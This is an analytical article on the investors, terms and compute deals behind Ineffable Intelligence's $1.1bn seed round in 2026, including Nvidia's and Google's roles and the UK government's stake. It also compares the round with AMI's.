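| Nvidia | Chipmaker | Participant | Yes, as a possible investor | |
| Google | Technology company, owner of DeepMind | Participant | Yes, as a possible investor | |
| British Business Bank | UK government's development bank | Participant | No | |
| Sovereign AI Fund | UK government fund | Participant | No | |
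| Wellcome Trust | Charity | Participant | No | |
| Angels | Individuals | Participants | No | Not public |

Sequoia's position changed the most on paper, from sole lead to one of two leads. The Next Web still described the round as led by Sequoia in April, but Sequoia's own partners, Huang and Lin, wrote that they were honoured to "co-lead" it.

### More investors for about the same money

The order in which the firms joined isn't public, nor is the amount any venture firm invested. Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence*, an entry in the firm's online portfolio, dates its investment only to 2026. The published lists of investors don't establish the order either, because they arrange the names differently. Tech.eu puts DST Global ahead of Index and Google, EQT Ventures puts it behind both, and the British Business Bank puts it second from last.

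The British Business Bank invested $20m, and The Next Web reported that Nvidia's venture arm invested at least $250m. That leaves at most $830m for the other eleven named investors and the angels. An equal split among the eleven would be about $75m each, enough for 1.5% of the company. The two leads presumably invested more and the smaller firms less, but a lead would have needed $510m, almost half the round, to buy 10% of Ineffable.

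The target grew by only about $100m between February and April, but in that time the press named ten investors for the first time. One of them was co-leading the round, so the ten together almost certainly put in more than $100m. Most of their money must therefore have gone toward the original $1bn. Some of it may have replaced money expected from Sequoia or from Microsoft, the only company in the February reports that is missing from the April lists. That part of the $1bn may also have been unclaimed, since Ineffable was still looking for investors in February.

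### Late-stage investors in a first round

Several of these firms don't usually invest in companies this young. DST Global became known for buying large stakes in internet companies such as Facebook before they went public. Goodwin, the law firm that acted for BOND, describes its client as supporting companies "from early scaling through to maturity", but Ineffable had nothing to scale yet. Huang is on Sequoia's growth team, which mostly backs companies that already have customers.

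The size of the cheques probably explains this. A specialist seed fund might invest $2m in a start-up, and a round of $1.1bn would need 550 such cheques. Flying Fish, the one seed specialist on the list, had to raise much of its share through a special purpose vehicle. Firms that routinely invest $50m or $100m at a time were better placed to fill the round, although they normally see sales figures first. Investing without those figures let them get in before any later round could raise the price.

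Unlike the other newcomers, Evantic is a young firm. Matt Miller, a former Sequoia partner, founded it in 2025. It offers founders access to a network of 150 people it calls "Legends". Miller may have heard about Ineffable from his old colleagues, though that is a guess.

DST Global, BOND and Evantic don't appear to have published their reasons for investing. EQT Ventures has, and its reasons are unusually scientific. Sriramagiri and colleagues write that if Ineffable succeeds, intelligence probably has a general structure that doesn't depend on human knowledge. They hope for a law of intelligence comparable to Darwin's law for life. That would be a remarkable discovery, but they don't explain how Ineffable would make money from it.

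### What Sequoia, Lightspeed and Index gave as their reasons

When the deal became public, all three firms published posts explaining why they had invested. The posts are promotional, and Lightspeed's includes an invitation to apply for jobs at Ineffable, but the firms praise different things.

Huang and Lin present the investment as a bet against the consensus. They call today's language models an extraordinary achievement but suspect that training on human data limits what they can do. Silver wants to use no human data at all, and Huang and Lin admire him for sticking to reinforcement learning after most of the field had moved on. They believe AI's biggest advances came from researchers who went against prevailing opinion.

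That argument leaves out the many researchers who ignored the consensus and were wrong. Huang and Lin also write that Silver "is proving" that agents trained purely in an environment can find non-human ways of reasoning, but the results they cite all come from his years at DeepMind, and the most detailed ones are about Go. The bet was also contrarian only among researchers, since a dozen other named investors made it at the same price.

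Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so its stake in Ineffable was not a bet against language models. Huang's profile on Sequoia's website, *Sonya Huang*, calls those two companies "the vanguards of this race". She lists Ineffable with them under scaling intelligence, along with Standard Intelligence, a small team trying to reach general intelligence by training on raw video. Sequoia profits from OpenAI and Anthropic if language models keep improving, and from Ineffable if they stall and Silver's approach works. It could therefore reasonably invest in Ineffable even if it thought the company would probably fail.

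Huang had also seen a bet of this kind pay off. She writes that she met OpenAI's team more than a year before ChatGPT came out, when it was still a research laboratory without a product, and Sequoia first invested in 2021. The firm has also missed companies. McEvoy, Weinberg and Liu report in *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* that it met the founders of the chip start-up Etched in 2023 and didn't join their seed round, then mounted a "charm offensive" to get into a much later round. They describe Sequoia as racing to win AI deals under Lin and Pat Grady after its previous leader left in November. That would make its partners reluctant to lose Silver to a rival, which fits their trip to London.

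Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) makes Ineffable sound much less like a gamble by presenting a system that learns without any human data as the next step in Silver's work. It describes his career as a decade of steadily removing human knowledge from AI systems. His early programs learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Later ones learned Go without a library of human games, and then chess and shogi from the rules alone. MuZero mastered games without being given the rules, and AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

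Lightspeed's account leaves out AlphaStar, which began by imitating recordings of human StarCraft II matches. It includes AlphaProof, but that system started from a language model already trained on human text. DeepMind returned to human data for both of these harder problems, and Ineffable plans to do without it on even harder ones. Silver's record shows that he can build systems that learn from experience, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so without human data in areas other than board games and simple video games.

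Lightspeed's other main reason is the team. It writes that many of Silver's staff had worked with him for years, and that researchers "do not gather around speculative bets". The first claim is plausible, although the post names only Silver. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, three of the six recruits whom Ineffable calls cofounders, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. The second claim is hard to accept, because researchers often join speculative projects, and a company with $1.1bn can pay them well even if the project fails.

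Index Ventures, which gives the most personal account, had known Silver only by reputation, and meeting him persuaded the firm to invest. Its partners "pushed hard on governance, on culture" and on his long-term plans, and came away convinced that he took the responsibility seriously. Index calls this shared sense of responsibility essential to its decision. It also believes the conversation gave Silver confidence in Index, which suggests that he was also choosing between investors.

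Index repeats only one of Silver's answers, though, that the company should represent "the best of humanity, for humanity". An outsider can't tell whether the hard questions led to a written commitment or just a good impression. Lightspeed's praise of Silver for thinking carefully about the effects of powerful systems is also hard to assess, because it gives no example.

All three firms' cases for investing rest on Silver. Lightspeed's is the easiest to check because it is based on published research, but there are two awkward exceptions. Sequoia's can't be tested until Ineffable has results, and Index's depends on a private conversation. In their posts, the firms explain why an investor would want a stake in Ineffable, but not why the company was worth $4bn before the round, rather than $2bn or $8bn, or how it might eventually earn revenue.

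### Why a company might want a second lead

Nobody involved has explained publicly why Ineffable took on a second lead and so many other investors when it was raising only about a tenth more money. Start-ups do this for several reasons, and any of them could apply here.

The simplest explanation for a second lead is that the first may not want to pay for most of a very large round. Sequoia could have agreed a price for $1bn of shares while intending to buy far less. A second lead invests another large sum, and its agreement to the price reassures smaller investors who can't examine the company as closely.

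A company that expects to spend heavily on computing also has to think about its next round. Early investors often have the right to buy enough new shares to keep their percentage. Suppose an investor owns 5% of a company that later raises $4bn by selling new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged company. The investor would have to buy $200m of those shares to keep its stake from falling to 4%. A seed fund would struggle to find that much, but a firm like DST Global or BOND might well have it. A founder who chooses such investors early starts the next round with some likely buyers.

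Splitting the shares among several investors can also protect the founder's control. Investors in a round usually hold their own class of shares, and certain decisions need the consent of a majority of that class. A firm that bought $600m of a $1.1bn round would hold about 55% of the class and could give or refuse consent alone. If two leads bought $300m each instead, each would hold about 27% and would need other investors' support. Silver had competing offers, so he was in a good position to ask for such an arrangement.

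Sequoia also has a potential conflict of interest, because it has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with Ineffable for researchers and computing power. A founder in that situation might want another large investor to turn to. Lightspeed also expects the leading language-model laboratories to "continue to produce enormous value", but two firms are less likely to have the same conflict at the same time.

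More investors bring more lawyers, more requests for information and a higher risk of leaks. An investor with 1% of a company also has little reason to spend much time on it. The investors following Sequoia and Lightspeed may each assume that those two firms have done the checking. In that case, a list of thirteen investors may reflect only two or three independent judgements of Ineffable, and the number of investors is weaker evidence of the company's quality than it seems.

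Even a small stake can lead a venture firm to other deals. Flying Fish reached Silver partly through an earlier investment in two former DeepMind engineers, and Index and Lightspeed may have hoped for similar introductions. *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) reported in September that Index and Lightspeed were in talks to lead a round of up to $700m for Emulate, which builds AI systems that simulate environments. Emulate's founders had worked on Genie, DeepMind's project in the same field. Both firms are big enough to have met the founders some other way, so the talks are only suggestive evidence that investing in Ineffable led to an introduction.

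### Who controls Ineffable, and Silver's pledge

Little is known about the terms that decide who controls the company. The announcements from Sequoia, Lightspeed and Index don't mention board seats, vetoes or voting rights, and Cooley gave only the amount, the valuation and the lead investors.

The best clue is the companies register, which lists a single owner, probably Silver, with at least 75% of the shares or votes. Under British company law, someone with 75% of the votes can change a company's articles of association, and someone with more than half can appoint or remove directors. If Silver held exactly 75% of the shares before the round, selling new shares equal to 21.6% of the company would have cut his stake to about 59%. He could still have chosen the board but couldn't have changed the articles alone. To stay at 75%, he would have needed about 96% beforehand, unless his shares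 carried extra votes.

So Silver very likely kept a majority. His control may still be limited, because investors usually negotiate a veto over a few major decisions, such as selling the company or issuing shares that would be repaid before theirs. The investors who put in $1.1bn probably have some protection of this kind, but they haven't disclosed any.

Silver's only known commitment about his shares is to give whatever he makes from them to charity. Tech.eu reports that he will do this through Founders Pledge, and that his pledge is the largest in the organisation's history. Founders Pledge describes itself as a community of entrepreneurs and investors who promise to give charity part of the money they get when they sell their shares. It also advises members on where to give.

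Tech.eu expects the pledge to amount to "multiple billions". A 75% stake held before the round would be worth $3bn on paper at the April price, so the estimate is reasonable if Ineffable holds its value. But charities receive nothing until Silver sells shares, and they may never receive anything if the company fails.

The pledge probably reassured some investors, because a founder who won't keep the proceeds has less reason to accept a lucrative early offer that would end the research. But it also weakens the financial incentive that investors normally rely on to keep a founder interested in the share price. The pledge covers only the proceeds, so Silver keeps his shares and their votes until he sells, and the reported terms don't limit how he may use them.

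## Nvidia, Google and Microsoft

Nvidia and Google, two of the three technology companies that the press linked to Ineffable in February, later invested. Both are on every full list of the April syndicate, while Microsoft, the third, isn't on any of those lists or in the shorter accounts by Muvija M, Quartz and SiliconANGLE.

Neither Microsoft nor Ineffable seems to have explained why Microsoft was absent from the deal. In April The Next Web mentioned that Microsoft had been in talks, but didn't comment on its absence. The February reports don't establish that Microsoft made an offer, so there is no evidence that it rejected the deal or that Silver turned it away.

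Nvidia and Google are corporate investors, meaning operating companies that buy shares in a start-up and may also sell to it or compete with it. Nvidia designs the chips that most AI laboratories use. Google rents out computing power and owns DeepMind, so it is both a supplier to Ineffable and a rival. Within two months of the April announcement, Ineffable had agreed to work with Nvidia's engineers and to rent Nvidia's chips from Google.

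### What Nvidia and Google paid

The only published figure for either company is The Next Web's unsourced report that Nvidia's venture arm invested at least $250m. Quartz repeated the number but credited The Next Web, so its report isn't independent confirmation. The Next Web took the $5.1bn valuation from Bloomberg and may have taken the $250m from there too, but that is a guess.

The figure is uncertain. The same article called Sequoia and Nvidia the confirmed investors and left out Lightspeed, the co-lead. In June, The Next Web's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* treated the $1.1bn round and the $5.1bn valuation as two separate events. The amount is still plausible, because several of the thirteen named investors are small, so a few of the others must have invested very large sums.

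If Nvidia invested $250m, it provided about 23% of the round and owns about 4.9% of the company at the post-money valuation. A larger investment would raise both percentages. At most $830m was left for the other investors, so no more than three of them could have matched Nvidia. Nvidia may therefore have invested as much as the two firms that led the round.

Even so, the stake is small for Nvidia. If Ineffable became ten times as valuable without issuing more shares, Nvidia's holding would be worth about $2.5bn, while its chip business brings in well over $100bn a year. Nvidia probably didn't invest mainly to profit from the shares.

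The size of Google's investment is still undisclosed. Ashurst, the law firm that advised Google on it, gave Ineffable's valuation but not the amount Google invested. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns two investment firms, GV and CapitalG, but Ashurst and the published lists of investors name Google itself. This suggests that Google had business reasons for investing as well as financial ones, though companies don't always use separate firms for the two kinds of investment.

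### Nvidia's work with Ineffable

In early May, about a week after the round became public, Nvidia announced that its engineers and Ineffable's were working together on a system for large-scale reinforcement learning. Nvidia didn't mention its investment or any purchase of chips in the announcement.

The technical problem is keeping the chips busy while a superlearner generates its own data. Engineers can plan in advance how to feed stored text to the chips, but each update to a superlearner changes the program that produces the next batch of data. For example, thousands of copies of the program may be acting at once while another group of chips trains it on the results. The copies waste time acting on an old version if updates arrive late, and the training chips sit idle if the copies are slow.

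Nvidia expects this to put extra strain on the connections between chips, on how fast the chips can read from memory, and on serving, which means running a trained model to produce outputs. Its engineers also think learning from experience so unlike human language may require new kinds of models and training methods.

Ineffable and Nvidia started on Grace Blackwell, an existing generation of Nvidia hardware, and planned to be among the first to try its successor, Vera Rubin. Ineffable gets help from Nvidia's chip experts and early access to the new hardware. Nvidia learns what this kind of training needs while it can still change the design of future chips, which take years to develop. If other laboratories follow Silver's approach, Nvidia will already know what hardware they need.

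Nvidia doesn't need Silver to be right, because it can profit from any approach that needs a lot of its chips. Bloomberg reported in March that Nvidia had also invested in AMI, Yann LeCun's laboratory, which hopes to build AI that can navigate the real world better than products such as ChatGPT.

A stake may also help Nvidia keep customers from using rival chips. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and rents them to other companies. Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said in 2025 that it would use TPUs for its research (Data Center Dynamics, 2025). TPUs would have been a natural choice for Ineffable too, because DeepMind trained AlphaZero on them and several of Silver's staff come from DeepMind. But the cluster Ineffable announced in June uses Nvidia's chips.

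### The agreement with Google Cloud

Google and Ineffable announced their agreement on 16 June, at a Google Cloud event in London, though Kahn dates the announcement to July. Under its terms, published on PR Newswire, Google Cloud became Ineffable's "preferred cloud partner". Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* called it the "exclusive" partner, which is a much stronger claim because a company with a preferred supplier can normally still buy from others.

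Ineffable will use one of the largest clusters of Google's A5X machines, which run on Vera Rubin chips. Both investors will supply the cluster, since Nvidia sells the chips to Google and Google rents the machines to Ineffable. Silver said that his company had "evaluated the space" and found Google the best fit for reinforcement learning. He wanted more than processors, and Google combines them with its own networking and storage. His interest in the network is sensible, because the chips in a reinforcement learning system spend a lot of time exchanging data.

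The companies didn't disclose the contract's value, its length or the number of chips. Buck wrote in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*, on Nvidia's blog, that A5X systems can grow to nearly a million Rubin chips. Ineffable can't be renting anywhere near that many with the money it has raised. At an assumed price of $5 per chip per hour, a million chips would cost about $44bn a year, or 40 times the entire seed round. Ten thousand chips would cost about $438m a year, which would use up the round in two and a half years even if Ineffable spent nothing on salaries. The real price may be quite different, but a company like this could quickly need more money.

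Google gains a paying customer that it can also use in its marketing. The Next Web described Ineffable as the kind of well-known laboratory that cloud companies compete hard to win, because its choice may persuade other laboratories. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, presented the deal as evidence that leading AI companies were choosing Google. The announcement, including his statement, did not mention that Google owned part of Ineffable.

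### Money that returns to investors as sales

Critics of AI deals often object to suppliers investing in start-ups that are also their customers. The start-up spends the investment on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports the money as sales. Outsiders then see strong demand for chips and a high valuation for the start-up, but the supplier's own money accounts for part of both.

Nvidia's investment in Thinking Machines, the laboratory founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, is more clearly tied to hardware purchases than its investment in Ineffable. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it is part of a broader deal under which the laboratory will buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Thinking Machines has also signed a multibillion-dollar computing agreement with Google. No outlet has reported that Nvidia or Google made a purchase a condition of investing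 in Ineffable.

Suppose Ineffable pays Google $500m for computing, and Google spends $300m of that on Nvidia chips. If Nvidia provided 23% of the seed round, about $68m of the $300m would be its own money returning. The other $232m would come from other investors, so most of the sale would be real demand. Google's own investment may be returning in the same way, but nobody can calculate how much without knowing what it invested.

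The effect on Nvidia's willingness to invest could be larger. If Nvidia made a $150m profit on those chips, and wouldn't have sold them otherwise, its $250m stake would have cost it a net $100m. In the earlier example with 100 million existing shares, Nvidia would be paying a net $16 for each $40 share. It could then accept a share price that an ordinary investor would find far too high, which would raise the startup's valuation.

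That calculation holds only if Nvidia would not have made the sale without investing. Defenders of these deals reply that a laboratory has to buy computing power anyway, and Ineffable plainly does. If it would have rented the same machines without Nvidia's investment, Nvidia gained no extra profit and paid the full $40. The same is true if Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, because it would have sold the chips in Ineffable's cluster to someone else. In return for the stake, the laboratory also gets engineering help and early access to new chips, which could be worth more to it than a slightly better price elsewhere.

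The reply is weaker on the choice of supplier. Ineffable had to buy computing power, but it didn't have to buy Nvidia's, and Google was already renting out an alternative. An investment could have influenced that choice without any formal condition, because a young company has good reason to keep a large shareholder happy. Or the investment may have had no effect, because Ineffable preferred Nvidia's hardware after testing both or because Google had more of it available.

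The objection looks weak as an explanation for Ineffable's valuation. Sequoia, which doesn't sell chips or computing power, was already leading the round at about the final price when Nvidia and Google were still possible investors. Seven other venture firms also invested. The prospect of Nvidia's money may have made such a large round easier to fill, but it isn't needed to explain the high price.

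It is harder to judge whether the investments inflated demand. The best evidence would be the investment agreements, which would show whether Ineffable promised to buy anything in return. The size of any such promise would also matter. If Google invested $50m and Ineffable agreed to buy $1bn of its services, most of that $1bn would come from sources other than Google. If the investment and the contract were both $250m, Google would come very close to buying its own services.

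The rental price would also help. If Ineffable pays more than similar customers, it may be returning part of the investment through the contract, while a discount would suggest it used its investors' interest to get a better deal. Details of the "rigorous evaluation" that Ineffable says it carried out before choosing Google would help too. A serious competing offer from another cloud company would suggest Ineffable was free to go elsewhere, but no other bidder has come forward.

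Some of this may already be on the public register. Suppliers sometimes pay for shares partly with credits for their own services. A British company that issues shares for anything other than cash has to describe what it received in its report of the allotment. A reference to computing credits in Ineffable's filings would be strong evidence that an investment and a purchase were linked. Filings that show only cash wouldn't rule out a separate agreement to spend it with a particular supplier.

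### Google as former employer and rival

Google has another reason to be interested in Ineffable: it used to employ much of the team. When four more DeepMind veterans joined Silver in September, Kahn linked their move to a wave of departures that had led some people to think DeepMind was struggling. Google can't stop researchers from leaving, but a stake in their new company lets it share in any success they have.

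The new recruits' jobs are similar to their old ones. Junhyuk Oh, who led the reinforcement learning work on AlphaStar, now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable. In 2025 he was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, and Kahn takes his hiring as a sign that Ineffable will try to automate some of its own research. Lasse Espeholt, who helped build Google's weather prediction models, oversees computing and infrastructure, which presumably includes dealing with Google as a supplier.

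If Silver's method works, it could reduce the value of Google's investment in Gemini and other language models. Google's stake in Ineffable would offset a little of that loss, and the cloud contract brings in revenue whether or not the research succeeds. Google may also hope to buy Ineffable one day, as it bought DeepMind in 2014, though neither company has suggested this.

The arrangement carries more risk for Ineffable, which will run its most important experiments on a competitor's machines. Cloud contracts normally forbid the provider from looking at a customer's code and data. But Google has to know how much computing Ineffable uses, and a sudden increase could be a sign that an experiment is going well. Large investors often receive regular financial reports too, although it isn't known whether Google does.

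Google also has to divide its chips between its own researchers and its customers. If chips ran short, Ineffable would be competing for them with DeepMind, which Google owns. Ineffable hasn't said whether its contract guarantees a certain amount of computing. It would have more protection if it also bought from other cloud companies, which it is free to do, or if it could get some computing from the British state. But moving a very large training system is slow and expensive, so once the work is under way, Google could become almost an exclusive provider rather than a preferred one.

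## The British government's investment

Two public investors bought shares in Ineffable in April, neither of which the February reports had mentioned. The British Business Bank invested $20m, and the Sovereign AI Fund, a government venture fund, invested a sum it won't disclose. Private investors had been competing for the shares since at least February, so it isn't obvious what the public money added.

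### The British Business Bank's $20m

The British Business Bank usually puts its money into venture funds, which then choose the companies, according to a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith on the government's new fund. It also buys shares directly, as it did in Ineffable through British Patient Capital, its wholly owned commercial subsidiary. By its own count, the bank had made nine AI investments in the previous 12 months, including one in the self-driving company Wayve.

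UKTN's *Ineffable Intelligence secures £814m seed round* (2026) converts the $20m to £14.8m. The investment is 1.8% of the $1.1bn round and buys about 0.4% of the company at the April valuation. In the earlier example with 100 million existing shares, the bank would own 500,000 of the 127.5 million shares after the round.

The bank's investment equals a fifth of the roughly $100m by which the round exceeded its February target. This doesn't prove that the bank caused a fifth of the increase, because all the investors' money was pooled. Without the bank, Ineffable could have sold the same shares to another investor, or raised $1.08bn, which newspapers would still have rounded to $1.1bn.

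### The Sovereign AI Fund

In September 2025 the AI minister, Narayan (2025), told Parliament in *Sovereign AI Unit* that the government had set up a unit with up to £500m to invest through the British Business Bank. By the following spring the plan had changed, and the fund now invests through British Technology Investments, a separate government-owned company, according to Narayan (2026) in *Sovereign AI Fund*. An independent committee takes most of the decisions, and the company's board may take exceptional ones. Ineffable therefore received money from two state investors. One team at Ashurst advised both, so they probably negotiated together.

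The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, launched the fund on 16 April, eleven days before Ineffable announced its round. She said in her speech that the fund had already made two direct investments (Kendall, 2026, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*). The first was in Callosum, which makes software that lets different kinds of chips work together. She didn't name the second, but it was almost certainly Ineffable, which the government later called the fund's second direct investment. The fund had apparently agreed to invest in Ineffable before officially opening, so at least one of the round's smaller investors had committed by mid-April.

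The size of Sovereign AI's investment is less clear. The UK government gives a typical range of £1m to £10m and treats individual amounts as commercially sensitive. Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company* does not give a more specific figure. Sovereign AI's web page *Backing British AI Startups* gives a maximum of £10m in its text but £20m in the description written for search engines. The table shows how much the two public investors would own together in each case, at UKTN's exchange rate.

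| Fund's cheque | Total public money | Share of the round | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1m ($1.4m) | $21.4m | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| £10m ($13.5m) | $33.5m | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| £20m ($27m) | $47m | 4.3% | 0.9% |

The government allows exceptions, so the fund could have invested more. But bringing the state's share of the company to 5% would have cost about £174m, more than a third of the fund's £500m budget. That budget also has to pay for research grants and other support. It may have grown since the launch, and Williamson (2026), in *Revealed*, put it at £640m in December.

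Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank, which had both invested in Ineffable, invested together in the chip designer Fractile in November, as announced in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).

### Supercomputers, visas and contracts

The government says the fund can offer start-ups help that private investors can't. The largest part of that help is free time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. Each start-up can get up to a million GPU hours, according to the university's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. A GPU hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the type of chip most laboratories use to train AI.

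A million hours would keep about 114 chips running for a year, while a cluster of 10,000 chips would use them up in just over four days. At $5 per chip per hour, the price assumed earlier for Google's machines, the time would be worth $5m. Ineffable raised 220 times as much. The allowance could still be useful for early experiments, before the company spends its own money on a larger run on Google's cloud.

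The visas are worth even less in cash. The government pays the fees for up to ten of them, which Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI Fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026) puts at £3,000 to £14,000 a person, so Ineffable would save £140,000 at most. Speed probably matters more to a laboratory trying to hire scarce researchers from abroad. The Home Office promises a decision within one working day and gives the companies a direct contact if an application stalls.

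The state may also become a customer. In May the government was considering research contracts of up to £5m each, with £96m available in total, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). The companies would keep the rights to what they invented. The fund also pays the legal fees of foreign start-ups that want to become British companies, but this doesn't help Ineffable, which has been British from the start.

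Most of this describes what the fund offers start-ups in general. In its post on the investment, Sovereign AI says it is supporting start-ups "including Ineffable" with supercomputers and visas, but gives no quantities. Ineffable isn't among the six companies that the government named in April as receiving supercomputer time. In July, EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026) listed Ineffable among the companies that received investment, but not among those that received supercomputer time. Ineffable may have received computing time since then, or may have access that it hasn't used.

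| Support | General offer | What is public about Ineffable |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Usually £1m to £10m | The fund invested an undisclosed amount |
| Supercomputer time | Up to 1 million GPU hours | The fund mentions access but no allocation |
| Visas | One-day decisions and ten free visas for each company it invests in | The fund mentions visas but not how many |
| Government contracts | Early chances to sell to the state | No contract announced |
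| Help with data, testing and regulation | Available to companies the fund supports | No specific help announced |

### Why the government wanted a stake

Ministers invested mainly to stop promising companies from leaving Britain. EMEA Finance reports that fewer than half of Britain's top AI academics stay in the country, and that many founders move to the United States once their companies reach a certain size. DeepMind, Silver's former employer, is a milder example. It began as a London start-up and still does much of its research there, but Google has owned it since 2014. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* argues that early investment keeps "expertise, decision making and economic value at home".

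The government also wants Britain to have its own AI, for its economy and national security, and to rely less on a few foreign technology companies. Ineffable fits that aim awkwardly because Americans led its round and it has chosen Google's machines and Nvidia's chips. But the fund "does not seek total self-sufficiency", as Narayan told Parliament in June. In the House of Lords, another minister defined sovereignty as having enough "capability, access and influence" to protect British interests, according to Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). A London laboratory that rents American chips could satisfy that definition, though influence is the hardest part because the state owns so little of Ineffable.

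The fund also hopes to make money. "We want Sovereign AI to create a return for the Exchequer, and it will," its spokesperson Michael Gaffney told EMEA Finance. He also said that the fund couldn't guarantee the success of every company it supports, so he was presumably promising a return on the whole portfolio. If Ineffable became ten times as valuable, the bank's $20m stake would be worth $200m, less any loss from dilution in later rounds. British taxpayers would get that return whether or not the company stayed in Britain.

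### Whether so small a stake changes anything

Economists judge this kind of spending by its additionality, meaning whether it causes something that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The case for investing in Ineffable is weak by that test. Sequoia was leading a round of about $1bn, at roughly the final price, two months before the fund launched. The company was already British, and Silver was a professor in London. There is no public evidence that he planned to move the company or that government money persuaded him not to.

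The money could also have made more difference at a smaller company. If the bank had put £14.8m into a start-up worth £50m after the investment, it would have owned about 30%, enough to give it real influence. The start-up might also have been unable to raise the money elsewhere.

Travers Smith criticises the fund more generally, arguing that Britain has enough seed funding but too little domestic money for companies that need to grow. Ineffable's case supports the claim about seed funding, though most of its known investors are foreign. The shortage of growth funding will matter if Ineffable needs several billion dollars more for computing. The fund's usual investments would be a very small part of a round that size. Travers Smith contrasts the fund with the European Union's planned €5bn Scaleup Europe Fund, which would invest at least €100m at a time and lead rounds itself. EQT, whose venture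 arm invested in Ineffable, is to manage the European fund.

In September, British technology executives asked the government for £20bn, 40 times the fund's original budget, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*. More money would let the state buy a meaningful share of a company like Ineffable. But a larger budget would not be evidence that such a company needs the state's money, and investing more in a company with plenty of willing investors could waste more.

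The government's best defence is that the stake costs little and gives it a relationship with a laboratory that might become very important. Officials now have a reason to talk to Silver regularly and can help with problems that money doesn't solve, such as a delayed visa. That may make him slightly more likely to keep expanding in London. Gaffney's argument that AI's economic impact will reward the fund overall is less convincing, because it would justify buying shares in almost any AI company at almost any price.

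The state has very little power as a shareholder. The bank provided 1.8% of the round, so if the new investors vote as a separate class, it has about 1.8% of that class's votes. Adding £20m from the fund would bring the state's share to only about 4%. Silver probably controls most of the company's votes. The government has stronger powers that don't depend on owning shares. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block a takeover that threatens national security, but they can't use the Act to stop a company from gradually hiring more of its staff in California.

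Mishcon de Reya's *Sovereign AI Fund* asks whether having the government as a shareholder will make deals less risky or complicate future rounds. Its stake in Ineffable is small, so neither effect is likely to be large. Although the AI minister said that Silver had "the full support of the British state", the bank's announcement ends with a notice that the investment does not imply government endorsement of Ineffable.

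### No published condition that Ineffable must stay

The announcements from the government, the bank, the fund and Ashurst don't mention a board seat, a veto, or any condition on where Ineffable must be based or how Silver must run it. Travers Smith writes that the fund doesn't require companies to remain in Britain and relies on "incentives, not mandates". Travers Smith thinks this is probably right, because compulsion rarely produces the best companies. The fund also advertises "market terms", and a private investor wouldn't normally insist that a company stay in one country.

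Members of the House of Lords pressed the government on this in June. One asked how it would keep the headquarters of growing companies in Britain. The minister pointed to public computing, government contracts and special zones for AI infrastructure, but didn't mention any binding commitment. Narayan had told Parliament in May that the government would judge the fund partly on how well it anchored companies in the country. The public terms don't show any duty for Ineffable to help meet that target.

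A stricter condition could exist in a side letter, a separate contract that investors sometimes use to record special rights. Side letters don't appear on the companies register. For example, the bank could have the right to demand its money back if Ineffable moved abroad. But $20m is less than 2% of what the company raised in April, so having to repay it is unlikely to stop a founder who has decided to leave.

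## The price beside other new AI laboratories

Ineffable's April round was Europe's largest seed round, as the company said, but it was only about $70m larger than the next largest. Another European laboratory had raised more than $1bn in March, between the first report of Ineffable's deal and its announcement.

### The European record

In February The Decoder treated the €105m seed round raised by Mistral, a French AI company, in 2023 as the European record. A $1bn round for Ineffable would have been about eight times as large. Arthur Mensch had left DeepMind to start Mistral, as Silver later did to start Ineffable. The nearest rival at the time was AMI, Yann LeCun's laboratory in Paris, which Sifted reported was in talks to raise €500m at a valuation of €3bn.

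AMI ended up with much more. On 10 March, three weeks after the Financial Times report on Ineffable, AMI announced raising $1.03bn (about €890m) at a pre-money valuation of $3.5bn, according to The Express Tribune's *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion* (2026). Hawley (2026), in *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Raises $1.03 Billion*, reported that LeCun called it "probably the largest" seed round for a European company. Oreskovic (2026), writing in Fortune, gave the claim without "probably".

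A $1bn round would have fallen $30m short of AMI's record in April. The final $1.1bn beat that record by about 7%. Even if the $1.1bn was rounded up from $1.05bn, the round would still have set a new record.

Cooley, Ineffable's law firm, stated the record as a fact, while Muvija M attributed the claim to the company. Lightspeed's lawyers at Goodwin (2026) wrote only that the round "is reported to be" the largest. Their caution is reasonable, because nobody keeps an official list and companies decide for themselves what to call a seed round. Still, AMI's is the only other European seed round known to have come close, and Kahn repeated the claim in September. In late April, The Next Web wrote that LeCun "is raising" about €500m, although AMI had announced nearly twice that almost seven weeks earlier. This made Ineffable's lead look far bigger than it was.

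Strong demand from investors could explain the growth of both Ineffable's and AMI's rounds. Nobody involved has suggested that Ineffable raised its target by $100m to overtake AMI, and the timing alone is poor evidence of that motive, since AMI's own round had grown by nearly 80% in a few weeks. AMI's price, like Ineffable's, may not have changed. At the exchange rate implied by AMI's figures, its $3.5bn pre-money valuation was about €3bn, the figure Sifted reported in February. If Sifted's figure was also pre-money, AMI sold more shares than planned at the price already under discussion.

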